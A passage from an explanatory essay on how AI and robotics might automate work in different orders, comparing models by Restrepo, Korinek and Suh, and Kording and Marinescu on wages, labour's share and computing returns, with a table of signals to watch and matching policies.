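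The reversed order should also give more warning, because a company has to buy robots, wait for them and install them, whereas replacing office workers may take only a software update once a company has reorganised.

Chinese manufacturing is the obvious place to look for signs of the reversed order. One sign would be output per worker rising much faster in Chinese factories and warehouses than in Chinese offices that use AI. China's large share of the world's new industrial robots does not show that robots there are ahead of office AI, since China also has more factory workers than any other country.

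### Investors withdraw early

In the original example, suppose investors stop adding capacity after year 2, when the capital cap is 8. Output then stays at 8 from year 3, and by year 5 it is 38 percent below the original figure. The other caps would probably grow more slowly too, because AI companies would have less computing power for training and robot makers would have less money for factories.

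Scarce computing power could make the transition easier for workers. In the second version of Restrepo's model, AI can already do the work, but the economy automates a task only when it has enough computing power to make that worthwhile. Workers move gradually out of each automated task. Some groups' pay may fall for a while, but total wages rise throughout. But Restrepo assumes that computing power keeps growing, and his model leaves out the job losses a financial crisis would cause.

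The right response depends on why investors left. If they left because AI companies had too few customers, computing would become cheaper, and subsidies for data centres would only add to the unused capacity. If lenders panicked while customers were still waiting for capacity, computing would become more expensive, and public loans to solvent builders could help.

### Capital binds last

Capital would be the last bottleneck if AI and robots could do all work and only the number of machines limited output. Restrepo expects most income to go to the owners of computing power in the long run. Suppose an economy has 100 workers and 100 units of computing power, each producing \$50,000 a year. Labour earns half of all income. After computing power doubles five times, output has risen from \$10 million to \$165 million. Each worker still earns \$50,000, but labour's share has fallen to 3 percent.

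Restrepo concludes that total wages would be at least as high as before such AI existed. He argues that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so they must earn at least that much in the market. But Korinek and Suh find that wages collapse once machines can do every task.

Korinek and Suh differ from Restrepo mainly on what else workers need. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages are high before full automation partly because people work alongside a lot of capital, which can later do their jobs instead. Restrepo accepts that his argument for the zone fails if its members have to compete with the AI economy for scarce resources such as land, though he expects AI to expand the supply of some of these resources.

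Redistribution could be cheap in this case. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) suggests giving a small part of the rapidly growing output to workers whose labour has lost value. In the example, a 5 percent tax on income from computing would pay each worker \$80,000 a year, more than the wage. Restrepo instead suggests treating computing power as a public resource and sharing the returns. Under either approach, governments would have to stop owners from moving their data centres to countries that do not tax them.

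Owners of computing power may not earn unusually high returns forever. Korinek and Suh expect returns to be high while computing power is scarce, and no higher than those on other capital once companies have built enough of it, though this could take a long time.

### What to watch

Prices and pay should reveal which order is unfolding better than GDP would.

| What binds | What an observer should see | Policy it favours |
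|---|---|---|
| Capital | Computing rents rise even as new data centres open | Faster grid connections and, in a credit panic, public loans |
| Reliability | Computing is cheap, but firms still pay people to check most AI work | Independent testing and clear liability rules |
| Absorption | Pay rises for specialists who fit AI into firms, and similar firms using the same AI get very different results | Management training and easier entry for new firms |
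| Physical | Manual pay rises relative to office pay, and robot orders grow quickly | Training, building permits and investment in machines |

Manual workers' pay is the easiest of these signs to misread. In Kording and Marinescu's model, it rises at first because physical work is scarce, then falls as office workers move into manual jobs. Physical constraints still bind at that point, but machines and buildings are now scarce rather than workers. Rents for cranes and warehouses would then be a better sign of those constraints than builders' pay.

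Robot orders are also ambiguous evidence, since they grow both when manual labour is expensive and when robots get cheaper. Rising orders together with rising manual pay would suggest a shortage of workers, whereas rising orders with falling manual pay would probably mean that robots were replacing people.

Kording and Marinescu also suggest watching the share of workers in the intelligence sector. In their model, automation can lower wages only if that share falls. In *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*, a summary for general readers, they write that the share has to rise, but this contradicts the derivation in their paper. They cite evidence that jobs such as food preparation have recently lost employment share, so under their model automation should be raising wages for now.

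Marinescu has proposed "AI Adjustment Insurance" and a "Digital Dividend", according to the podcast High Variance. Such insurance would help whether AI or robots displaced workers first. Marinescu and Restrepo both sit on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, though neither proposal obviously favours AI companies.

Other policies could backfire if the order were reversed. Kording and Marinescu suggest slowing automation while investing in physical capital, which would give office workers time and better equipment for their new jobs. Korinek and Suh find that slowing automation can benefit workers substantially but gives up a growing share of output. Kording and Marinescu also suggest taxing virtual substitutes for in-person services. That would protect manual workers if offices changed first, but if robots came first, it would tax the kind of work that displaced warehouse staff were trying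 to enter.
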